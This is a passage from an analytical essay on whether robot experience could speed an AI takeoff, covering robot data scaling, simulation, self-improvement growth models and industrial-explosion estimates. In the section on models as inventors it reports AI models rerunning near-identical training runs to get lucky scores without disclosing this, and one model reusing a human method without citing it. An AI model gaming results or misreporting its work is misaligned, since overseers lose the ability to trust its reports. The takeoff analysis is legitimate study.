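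By this measure, language models gain less from extra data than robots do, although the two kinds of error aren't equivalent, since a small improvement in predicting text can bring a large gain in ability. Language models also had more data available, because people had already written the text. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of usable text and says no comparable stock of robot data exists. Robots may learn well from physical experience, but most of that experience still has to be produced.

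Varied experience helps a robot more than repetition does, which favors wheels over a treadmill. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that robots handled new places and objects better when they had trained with more places and objects, and that the improvement roughly followed a power law. Adding demonstrations without adding places or objects produced no clear power law. Sartor and Thompson give the exponents for variety as 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the error takes only about two to five times as many places or objects.

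Precision requires much more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the margin of error a task allows and c is a constant for that task. As the margin shrinks toward c, the number of demonstrations needed grows without limit.

### Better learners

A defender of the premise can object that a smarter AI would learn more from each hour, which would change the curve rather than move the AI along it. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) provides good evidence for this, reporting that NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2 averaged 71 percent success across 50 tasks after a single demonstration of each, and 95 percent after five.

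On one set of tasks, Generalist's previous model failed 36 percent of the time. Its successor, GEN-1, was trained on not quite twice as much data and failed 1 percent of the time. At the median exponent, that much extra data would have cut failures by only about an eighth. The company also credits better training methods, more computing power and practice by trial and error.

Abilities can also appear suddenly. In 18 of the 275 data studies that Sartor and Thompson collected, robots never succeeded with the smallest amount of data but began to succeed with more. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that this could happen because a model that has learned enough separate behaviors can combine them in ways nobody demonstrated. One of the company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and put the extra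 one back in the bin, which surprised the people who had trained it.

So the curve does not set a fixed speed limit. But the largest of these gains came mostly from better software and more computing, and AI doesn't need a body to write better software. If AI began to discover such methods itself, that would be the familiar scenario of a takeoff inside computers, with better robots as one of its products.

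### Fleets that learn on the job

Levine expects robots to supply more and more of their own experience. He describes a flywheel in which a robot that can do one useful job competently collects data as it works, and the data improve the model so that it can take on a wider range of jobs. People working alongside a robot can correct it, sometimes just by telling it what to do next. In 2025 Levine told Patel that five years was a good median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself.

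Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that there is a "chicken-and-egg problem" because robots have to be useful before their work can produce good data, but making them useful takes data. Levine wrote in his summary of a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations.

Once a fleet is running, its size matters a great deal at first. In the first table above, 1,000 robots cut the error to an eighth in six weeks, which from outside would look like a sudden leap in motor skill. But the next halving takes them about a year, and the one after that takes more than ten. To keep up the pace, the fleet has to keep growing. If the total data grow exponentially, so that D is proportional to e^(gt), then the error is proportional to e^(−agt), and

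time to halve the error = time to double the data ÷ a.

When a is 0.3 and the data double every year, the error halves every 3.3 years. To halve it every month, the data would have to grow about tenfold each month, so a fleet of 1,000 robots would have to grow to around a billion within six months. The part of Levine's argument that resembles a self-improvement loop is that better robots would attract more buyers, but factories would still have to build those robots.

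Self-driving cars are the obvious precedent, because they are AI on wheels and collect data as they work. Google began its project in 2009, and Patel objected in 2025 that such cars were only then reaching the public. Levine replied that software for understanding a scene was poor in 2009 and is much better now. He added that a robot washing dishes can break one, correct its mistake and learn from it, while a car's mistakes are too dangerous for that. These are fair reasons to expect household robots to improve faster than cars did. The sixteen years are also a poor measure of how quickly driving experience improves a car, since the early cars could not make full use of it.

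Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, gives two examples of working flywheels. Waymo's robot taxis use the data they collect to learn related skills, such as merging onto highways, though people still log in to guide them through unfamiliar situations. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded the second example, Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. Over four years, the machines collected 22 robot-years of data and sorted more than 100 million packages. If those were years of running time, each machine handled about 520 packages an hour. Each drops a package a few times an hour, so the error rate is somewhat under 1 percent.

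At the median exponent, halving those drops through experience alone would take another 515 robot-years of data. Collecting that much would take more than 90 years at the average pace of those four years, or 4.6 years if the total data doubled every year. Ambi's engineers can also improve the machines in other ways, and Goldberg credits the company's success partly to conventional engineering.

A working fleet also has fewer mistakes to learn from as it improves. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts produces ten failures in 1,000 attempts, while one that fails once in 10,000 needs 100,000 attempts. Checking for improvement gets slower too. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car makes a certain error less than once in a million miles, engineers need it to drive about three million miles without that error.

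None of this directly measures how fast a flywheel turns. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing curves mostly describe training before a robot goes to work, or extra computation during a single attempt, rather than a robot that keeps adding to its skills on the job. A robot that learns well on the job might beat these estimates, but it would still need a new source of speed for every further halving.

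### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of, which paired video with motor commands, held about one year of data. If robots collected one year of data per year, they would need 100,000 years to catch up. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long, and he wants companies to put robots to work sooner by combining AI with conventional engineering. He was still making this case in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

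One reply, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, shrinks a similar gap to less than a year:

1. The target is 2 trillion useful tokens, about as many as the language model Llama 2 trained on.
2. A robot that produced ten useful tokens a second would need more than 6,000 years. The post allows for wasted time and rounds this up to 70,000.
3. A fleet of 1,000 robots brings it down to 70 years.
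4. Simulation cuts the time tenfold, and so does video of people, which leaves 0.7 years.

The last step is too generous. The post assumes ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for each year of robot data. It multiplies the two savings to get 100 years of data per robot-year because it assumes that simulation and video teach different things, though it says this may be false. If the savings add instead, each robot-year brings 21 years of data, and the project takes 3.3 years. Still, a gap of three years is far shorter than one of 100,000 years.

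Companies have meanwhile collected far more data than Goldberg described. According to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours around 2023, before a group of laboratories pooled about 2,000 hours in a collection called Open X. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) and Dyna Robotics (2026) describe other very large collections:

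| Collection | Hours | Whose movements |
|---|---|---|
| Open X | 2,000 | Robots |
| ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset according to Understanding AI | 3,500 | Robots |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, first stage of training | 100,000 | People using handheld grippers |
| GEN-1 | More than 500,000 | People wearing sensors |
| DYNA-2 | More than 1 million | People, filmed from their own point of view |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 877 million | None yet |

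At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was adding in November 2025, reaching the last row would take about 1,700 years. About 440,000 people, each recording 2,000 hours of work a year, could do it in one year. That would be enormously expensive but physically possible. The time limit on a single body is therefore weaker than it looks, because billions of human bodies already move very well.

### Learning from people's movements

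Several companies now train robots mainly on people's movements, and the robot's own body supplies only a little data at the end. GEN-1's basic training included no robot data. Generalist then used about an hour of robot data for each task the model mastered. Dyna Robotics reports that 13 minutes of data were enough for its DYNA-2 model to twist open a bottle cap with a pair of robot hands. Like the carried kittens, these models learned mostly without moving, but a short period of practice made up for it.

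More practice on the robot still helps at about the expected rate. ETV Bharat reports that Xiaomi's model succeeded at 75 percent of attempts with up to ten hours of demonstrations per task, and at 85 percent with up to 40. Four times the data cut failures from 25 to 15 percent, which implies an exponent of about 0.37, close to Sartor and Thompson's average of 0.357 for real robots.

It is less certain how much the human data help. Dyna Robotics says that more pretraining raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of video and found that the model's error in predicting human actions fell smoothly as the amount of human data grew, with no sign of leveling off. That error also strongly predicted how well real robots performed. But the relationship was log-linear, so each equal reduction in error required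 ten times as much data as the last, and collecting enough data for further gains could become too expensive.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful comparison, keeping the amount of robot training fixed while increasing the human data a hundredfold, from about 18 hours to about 1,850. The researchers tested two kinds of model on robot recordings that neither had seen. Error in predicting wrist position fell by 19 to 20 percent on recordings of real robots and by 10 to 15 percent in simulated kitchens, but error in predicting the fingers did not fall consistently. In the simulated kitchens, one model's success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent and the other's from 39.6 to 45.4 percent.

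Those wrist errors imply exponents of only about 0.02 to 0.05. Even at 0.05, halving the error would take more than a million times as much human data. The study's dataset is small compared with the companies' collections, and the team kept the length of training the same, so larger models trained for longer may do better. The result for fingers is still concerning, because fingers do the delicate work and are where a robot hand differs most from a human one.

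Variety helped here too. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of human recordings with a similar amount from a single source, the wrist error was roughly three to six times as large.

### Practice faster than real time

Simulation lets a robot gain more than one minute of experience per minute. Understanding AI reports that Figure, a humanoid robot maker, said in 2025 that it could produce years of simulated practice in a few hours. A year of practice every hour would be almost 8,800 times real time. Most of the speed comes from running many virtual robots at once. Understanding AI also describes a model from Skild that trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years and could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

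Nearly every company that makes humanoids teaches them to walk this way. Using hands is harder to simulate. Walking mostly involves the robot's own weight and the ground, while threading a cable involves friction, bending and many small contacts that keep changing. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimeter can cause a robot to drop a glass of water.

A robot learning by trial and error also needs an occasional success to learn from. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot could not learn to hammer a nail when its only reward was for finishing the job. With extra rewards for each step, it learned in 50 hours but used an awkward grip. After 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours.

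These limits are shrinking. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated movement in 94,200 virtual scenes. It could then control a real robot in simple tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left cloth, food and tight-fitting parts for future work. By November 2026, according to Docca, NVIDIA's tools could simulate cables, cloth and a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip, and one company was using them to train a robot arm to swap network cables.

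The sim-to-real gap adds a floor to the learning curve:

E = k·D^(−a) + E₀,

where E₀ is the error that remains because the simulation is wrong. Suppose that a real robot fails 25 percent of the time, and 5 points of that come from errors in the simulated physics. A million more years of practice in the same simulation could bring failures down to 5 percent but never lower. To reduce E₀, engineers have to measure the real world and correct the simulation.

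This is why robots can't simply copy the success of AI at the board game Go, where a program became better than the best human players by playing millions of games against itself. The rules of Go are complete, so a simulated game is the same as a real one, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how wet laundry behaves. As Levine told Patel, experience that an AI makes up lets it rehearse, but doesn't teach it anything new about the world.

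An AI can also learn its own simulator from video. DreamDojo, a world model that VentureBeat describes, learned from 44,000 hours of video of people and predicts what a robot would see after each action. It runs at ten frames a second for more than a minute, according to *DreamDojo World Model Trains Robots from 44,000 Hours of Human Video*. That is about real time, so a single copy gathers experience no faster than a robot would, but engineers can run many copies at once without damaging real objects. NVIDIA used similar software to generate training data for an earlier robot model in 36 hours, about 60 times as fast as collecting the data by hand, which would have taken nearly three months.

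Learned simulators also need data, however, and their predictions of physics may improve slowly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment in which, as training data increased, the error in predicting what would happen next fell with an exponent of 0.11, while the error in predicting the reward fell with an exponent of 0.96. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, and halving the error in predicting what happens next takes about 545 times as much. The figures come from a single simulated task and one type of network, so other systems may do better.

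If simulation eventually becomes good enough, the bottleneck will be computing power rather than robot bodies. That could still be a serious limit. Sartor and Thompson found only one study of how robot performance improves with computing power, and its median exponent implies that halving the error takes 736 times as much computing power. But data centers can expand without more robots, and robots would be needed mainly to check and correct the simulation. ToddlerBot's training was already close to this, since most of it took place in simulation before the robot stepped onto the treadmill.

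## What AI research needs from the physical world

The argument's fourth premise is that whatever an AI gains from movement makes it better at improving AI, or at building more machines. To see what movement could contribute to AI research, it helps to look at what researchers do when they improve a model:

| Step | What researchers do | What they need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Propose a change to the network, the data or the training method | Knowledge of what has worked before |
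| Code | Write the change into software and debug it | Computers |
| Training run | Adjust the network's weights on a large number of chips | Chips, electricity and time |
| Measurement | Test the new model and compare it with the old one | More chips, and tests that are hard to cheat |

Every step of AI research happens inside computers, and a robot's movement doesn't directly speed up any of them. Movement could still help indirectly if it made a model better at programming or gave it better ideas. But in Google DeepMind's tests of *SIMA 2*, the model's programming scores fell after it learned to act.

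AI systems already do much of the work in the table. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug, optimize training and run experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI is also getting better at choosing what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time.

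AI already helps to improve AI, and it didn't need a body to start doing so. Whether this leads to a hard takeoff depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

### When improvement speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of the software. If A doubles, researchers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about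 a quarter.

When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate.

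Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take just under three years. If the two values are swapped, ten doublings take about ten years. So a small difference in the exponents matters a lot, but even the faster case doesn't start as a hard takeoff.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give more dramatic estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite values of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three subfields of AI. Their coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months if AI took over all the research, the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else ran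 short.

A robot's experience could raise R in the equation by making the AI a better researcher, or raise A directly by serving as training data that improves the software. Neither effect requires legs or wheels in particular, and robot experiments so far have produced little evidence of either effect.

### An input that doesn't speed up

The calculation changes if research also needs something that AI can't multiply. Suppose that half of the time it takes to get a research result goes into thinking and coding, and the other half into waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, research as a whole goes

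1 ÷ (½/s + ½)

times as fast. When s is 10, that comes to 1.8 times. When s is 100, it is 1.98 times, and no value of s takes it past 2. A comment on an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, makes the same point about programming. If non-coding work took up half of researchers' time and nothing can replace it, free code can at most double their output.

In the growth equation, this puts a ceiling on R. If R can at most double and λ is 0.6, progress can reach at most about 1.5 times its earlier rate. It then slows down, even though λ is larger than β, because R has stopped rising while ideas keep getting harder to find.

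This limit can rise, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model in which better AI shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the slow part in the example shrinks from half of the work to a twentieth, the limit rises from 2 to 20. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect progress in spurts, because AI will speed up some parts of training much more than others, and some parts have little room left to improve. For example, code that already gets half of the possible speed out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

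The same arithmetic shows how much a need for physical experience would slow a takeoff. If a tenth of the time spent on AI research were unavoidable waiting for robots, AI could make the research at most ten times as fast. If waiting took up nine tenths of the time, AI could make the research at most 11 percent faster.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best public evidence on the loop's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

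Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from the use of AI. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

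AI mostly assisted human researchers. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly in informal polls, and a person can speed up without the company speeding up as much. The gap between 12 and 2 is also roughly what we would expect if much of the work is waiting for things AI can't speed up.

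METR investigated whether a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant shortage, though its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends this by saying the details could give others a roadmap for going faster.

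The index may also overstate the models' abilities, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Still, doubling the pace is a large effect, and Anthropic achieved it without using its models in robots. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away.

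One doubling is a short trend to extrapolate from. If the pace doubled every year from here, it would take almost five more years to fit a year of progress at the old rate into a week. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also shows that speed is a poor guide to whether self-improvement is sustaining itself. As with Fermi's reactor, that depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be fast below that threshold, and a system can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

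Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the threshold is. In their data, software has to improve by about 15 percent to gain one point on the Epoch index. They also assume, based on past trends, that increasing research effort by a given percentage eventually improves the software by about the same percentage. For the loop to sustain itself, each new point therefore has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

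Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. They took the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They think even fourfold is too high, but also that the return per point has been rising. They estimated this in September 2026, before METR published its findings, so the threshold may be closer now.

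### Models as inventors

To run the loop alone, AI has to invent new methods as well as help people with theirs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains AI models, to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that technique.

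Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for this and excluding gains due to luck. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and neither explained this properly in its write-up.

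Newer models then tried the task after training on data that probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

One invention is a small sample, but a different kind of test supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton team gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors reviewed both results and rejected them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the results, which may have counted against the agents, but the team's analysis of the logs also showed that the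 agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

The agents also had feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to what they had already written. Years of doing research seem a much more likely source of research judgment than a lifetime of physical experience, though physical experience may also help people learn when to abandon a bad plan. An AI can practice research on a computer.

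### The fight over experiment computing

The most disputed limit on a software-only takeoff, in which AI improves through better software on existing chips, is the supply of computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, if it costs the same to run as today's systems, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the chips it already has. These AI researchers would all have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Experiments already use most of AI companies' computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing power for the final training runs of its models.

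Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. When σ is above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it with more or better researchers, so the condition for accelerating growth is still that λ exceeds β. When σ is below 1, the shortage puts a ceiling on R. An explosion then requires β to be negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers would then set off an explosion on their own.

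They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

But models also grew much larger, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model became more expensive. If the unit is an experiment of that size, the companies were spending more on the input whose price was rising fastest, which suggests that they couldn't do without it. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

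Both estimates rest on the same 27 observations, one for each company and year, and on a guess that computing for research was always a third of computing for training. The data can't show which version is right, which depends on whether a small experiment can predict what will work in a large model. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand of them with the computing that one full-size experiment would use. For this to keep a takeoff going, AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions as models grew. Chan and colleagues note that predictions from very small experiments are already possible for some questions, and that research could improve them.

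Larger training runs may be necessary too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in software helped mainly in larger models. If that is generally true, millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would soon have many good ideas they couldn't use. The pattern may instead reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies that expected to have more chips every year had little reason to search for methods that didn't need more.

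Training time is a separate limit. A training run can take three months or more, and if each generation has to wait for one, there can be at most four generations a year, however clever the AI is. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving a finished model or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

### Thinking and finding out

People have argued for much longer about whether any mind, however intelligent, can learn more than its evidence supports. In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, used the title word to name the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly argued that no mind could work out how to stop aging by reading the existing literature, because the necessary observations aren't in it. Somebody has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than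 cells age. He also wrote that AI would have to be embodied in the world to be useful, and that the world would often set its pace. So Kelly accepts something close to the first premise of the embodied takeoff, but uses it to argue against a takeoff.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to find rare failures on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Much of what organizations know isn't written down, and some knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which a faster computer does not shorten. These are good reasons to expect slow change in medicine or transport, but they are less convincing about AI research itself, where a model can test a change to its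 own code without trials on roads or people.

Yudkowsky took the opposite position in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In it, a human race much cleverer than ours receives a sparse message from another universe, with years between its parts. People use the time to extract everything they can from each part and work out a surprising amount about the senders. An AI that thinks much faster than people would have the same advantage over us. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

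The blogger titotal answered no in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), because a few video frames fit many simpler explanations and contain no visible trace of relativity. A rough calculation supports this. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's account of gravity by about one part in a billion. Over a one-meter fall, the difference is roughly a nanometer, hundreds of times smaller than a wavelength of visible light.

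Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider the theory, not that it would know it was true, but the argument is about that difference. When two theories predict the same picture, the picture can't show which is correct, and more thinking doesn't change that. An AI researcher with several untested training methods is in a similar position. The researcher can rule out the silly ones by thinking, and a better mind will rule out more, but it still has to run experiments on chips to choose between the rest. Yudkowsky's view best fits mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without any new observations.

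### The case for slow contact with the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI sealed in a data center to keep improving at its tests without becoming much better at anything else.

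Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it has practiced. It learned to program well because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. In Reed's example, Claude can write persuasive strategy tips for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because a model that learns from advice learns to produce good-looking advice. No public archive records every step of closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group, so a model that could learn more from each example would still have no examples to learn from.

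He also doesn't think an AI could simulate the missing practice, because it would have no way of checking whether its imagined customers behave like real ones. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, since people discover what they are willing to buy only when somebody offers it to them. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for a long board game, only to see his plans fail within five minutes of meeting the other players.

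Reed writes that intelligence "can't explode in a vacuum" because AI researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best. This is his answer to the objection that a superhuman AI could leave the data center knowing little and then learn everything quickly.

I think Reed overstates how specific the practice has to be. GPT-6 Astra beat specialized robot models without any training for the robot it controlled, which is hard to explain if AI only gets good at what it has practiced. His argument also allows for a fast takeoff in programming and AI research, which he treats as exceptions. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and point out that it could spread. An AI superhuman only at AI research might discover how to learn other things from very little experience.

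If Reed is right, AI needs contact with the world, mainly with customers, markets and opponents, and it can reach most of them over the internet. He mentions robots only as a later way of giving AI more to act on. Putting a robot on a treadmill would supply none of the missing information, and a delivery robot would supply only a little, slowly.

### Laboratories, chips and power

Some physical inputs limit what AI can achieve. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than a computer's. Automated laboratories can speed up this feedback. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Burger, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, describes a wheeled robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used instruments designed for people. It searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from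 water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments, or one every 17 minutes, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

Here, movement and feedback did work together to produce a discovery. The robot carried samples from one bench to the next, but it learned nothing from driving. The useful data came from an instrument that measured hydrogen, so a fixed machine with a conveyor belt would have given the search program just as much information about chemistry.

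Speeding up laboratory work can also shift the difficulty to judging the results. In 2023, Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Schoop and colleagues (2024) reexamined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The automated analysis had misread the X-ray measurements, and many of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds with their atoms in a less orderly arrangement. The robot arms worked, but the system judged its results poorly, as did the AI agents that tried to do research on AI.

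AI research needs chips and electricity, but rarely a chemistry laboratory. Software can improve as fast as researchers can test it, whereas making better chips, or more of them, usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, its owners buy more chips, and the chips produce better AI. That loop would ease the shortage of experiments, but it depends on power supplies, investors and local support. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States. Robots could matter a great deal to this loop if they could build power plants, data centers and chip factories faster than people can.

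## Robots that build more robots

Physical production is the one self-improvement loop that an AI can't run without bodies of some kind. Robots would build more robots, along with the mines, chip factories and power plants that robots and AI depend on. The larger stock of machines would then build the next batch. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion. It only requires robots to multiply, so the fourth premise could hold for physical growth even if moving around never made an AI better at research.

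### How long a fleet takes to double

Suppose that one more robot costs K, including its share of the factories, tools and power supply it works with. Each year it produces output worth Y, after materials, electricity and repairs, and its owners spend all of that on more robots and factories. A fleet of N robots then grows at the rate

dN/dt = (Y/K)·N,

which gives

doubling time = ln 2 × K/Y,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If K is $60,000 and Y is $40,000, the fleet doubles in about a year.

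A factory under construction produces nothing, so there is also a delay. If T is the time between spending the money and putting the new machines to work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = (Y/K)·e^(−gT).

The table shows how the illustrative fleet responds to changes in each number:

| Cost per robot, K | Yearly output reinvested, Y | Delay, T | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $40,000 | None | 12.5 months |
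| $30,000 | $40,000 | None | 6.2 months |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | None | 25 months |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | 6 months | 16 months |
| $60,000 | $400,000 | None | 1.2 months |
| $60,000 | $400,000 | 6 months | 3.8 months |

Construction delays have little effect on a fleet that grows slowly, but they become the main limit on growth as it speeds up. With a six-month delay, a tenfold increase in each robot's output makes the fleet grow only about four times as fast. To double every month with that delay, the fleet would have to grow 64-fold while a single batch was being built, so each $60,000 robot would have to produce about $32 million worth of machinery a year.

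Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Reaching 100 million would require between 12 and 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at 12.5 months per doubling or four years at 3.8 months. Help from the rest of the economy could speed up the early doublings. Even so, these times are much longer than a hard takeoff, which would take days to months.

### Estimates for a whole economy

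The wages a robot saves are a misleading guide to K and Y. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. In the formula, that payback time would double the fleet every month. But the calculation leaves out most of K. A robot welder also needs a factory, a power supply and steel, and these run short once robots are plentiful.

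Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, therefore uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. From these, Binder estimates that the whole system could double about once a year with the production methods of 2017, if machines did all the work and everything the system made was reinvested. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, gives a similar figure for full automation.

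The economy grows much more slowly today because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces equipment that has worn out.

Binder gives the details in a series of posts. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* includes a pessimistic case in which robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the computing power. The economy still doubles in just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* redesigns production for cheap robot labor, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* asks how quickly a solar power system could replace the energy and equipment that went into it:

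| What Binder assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
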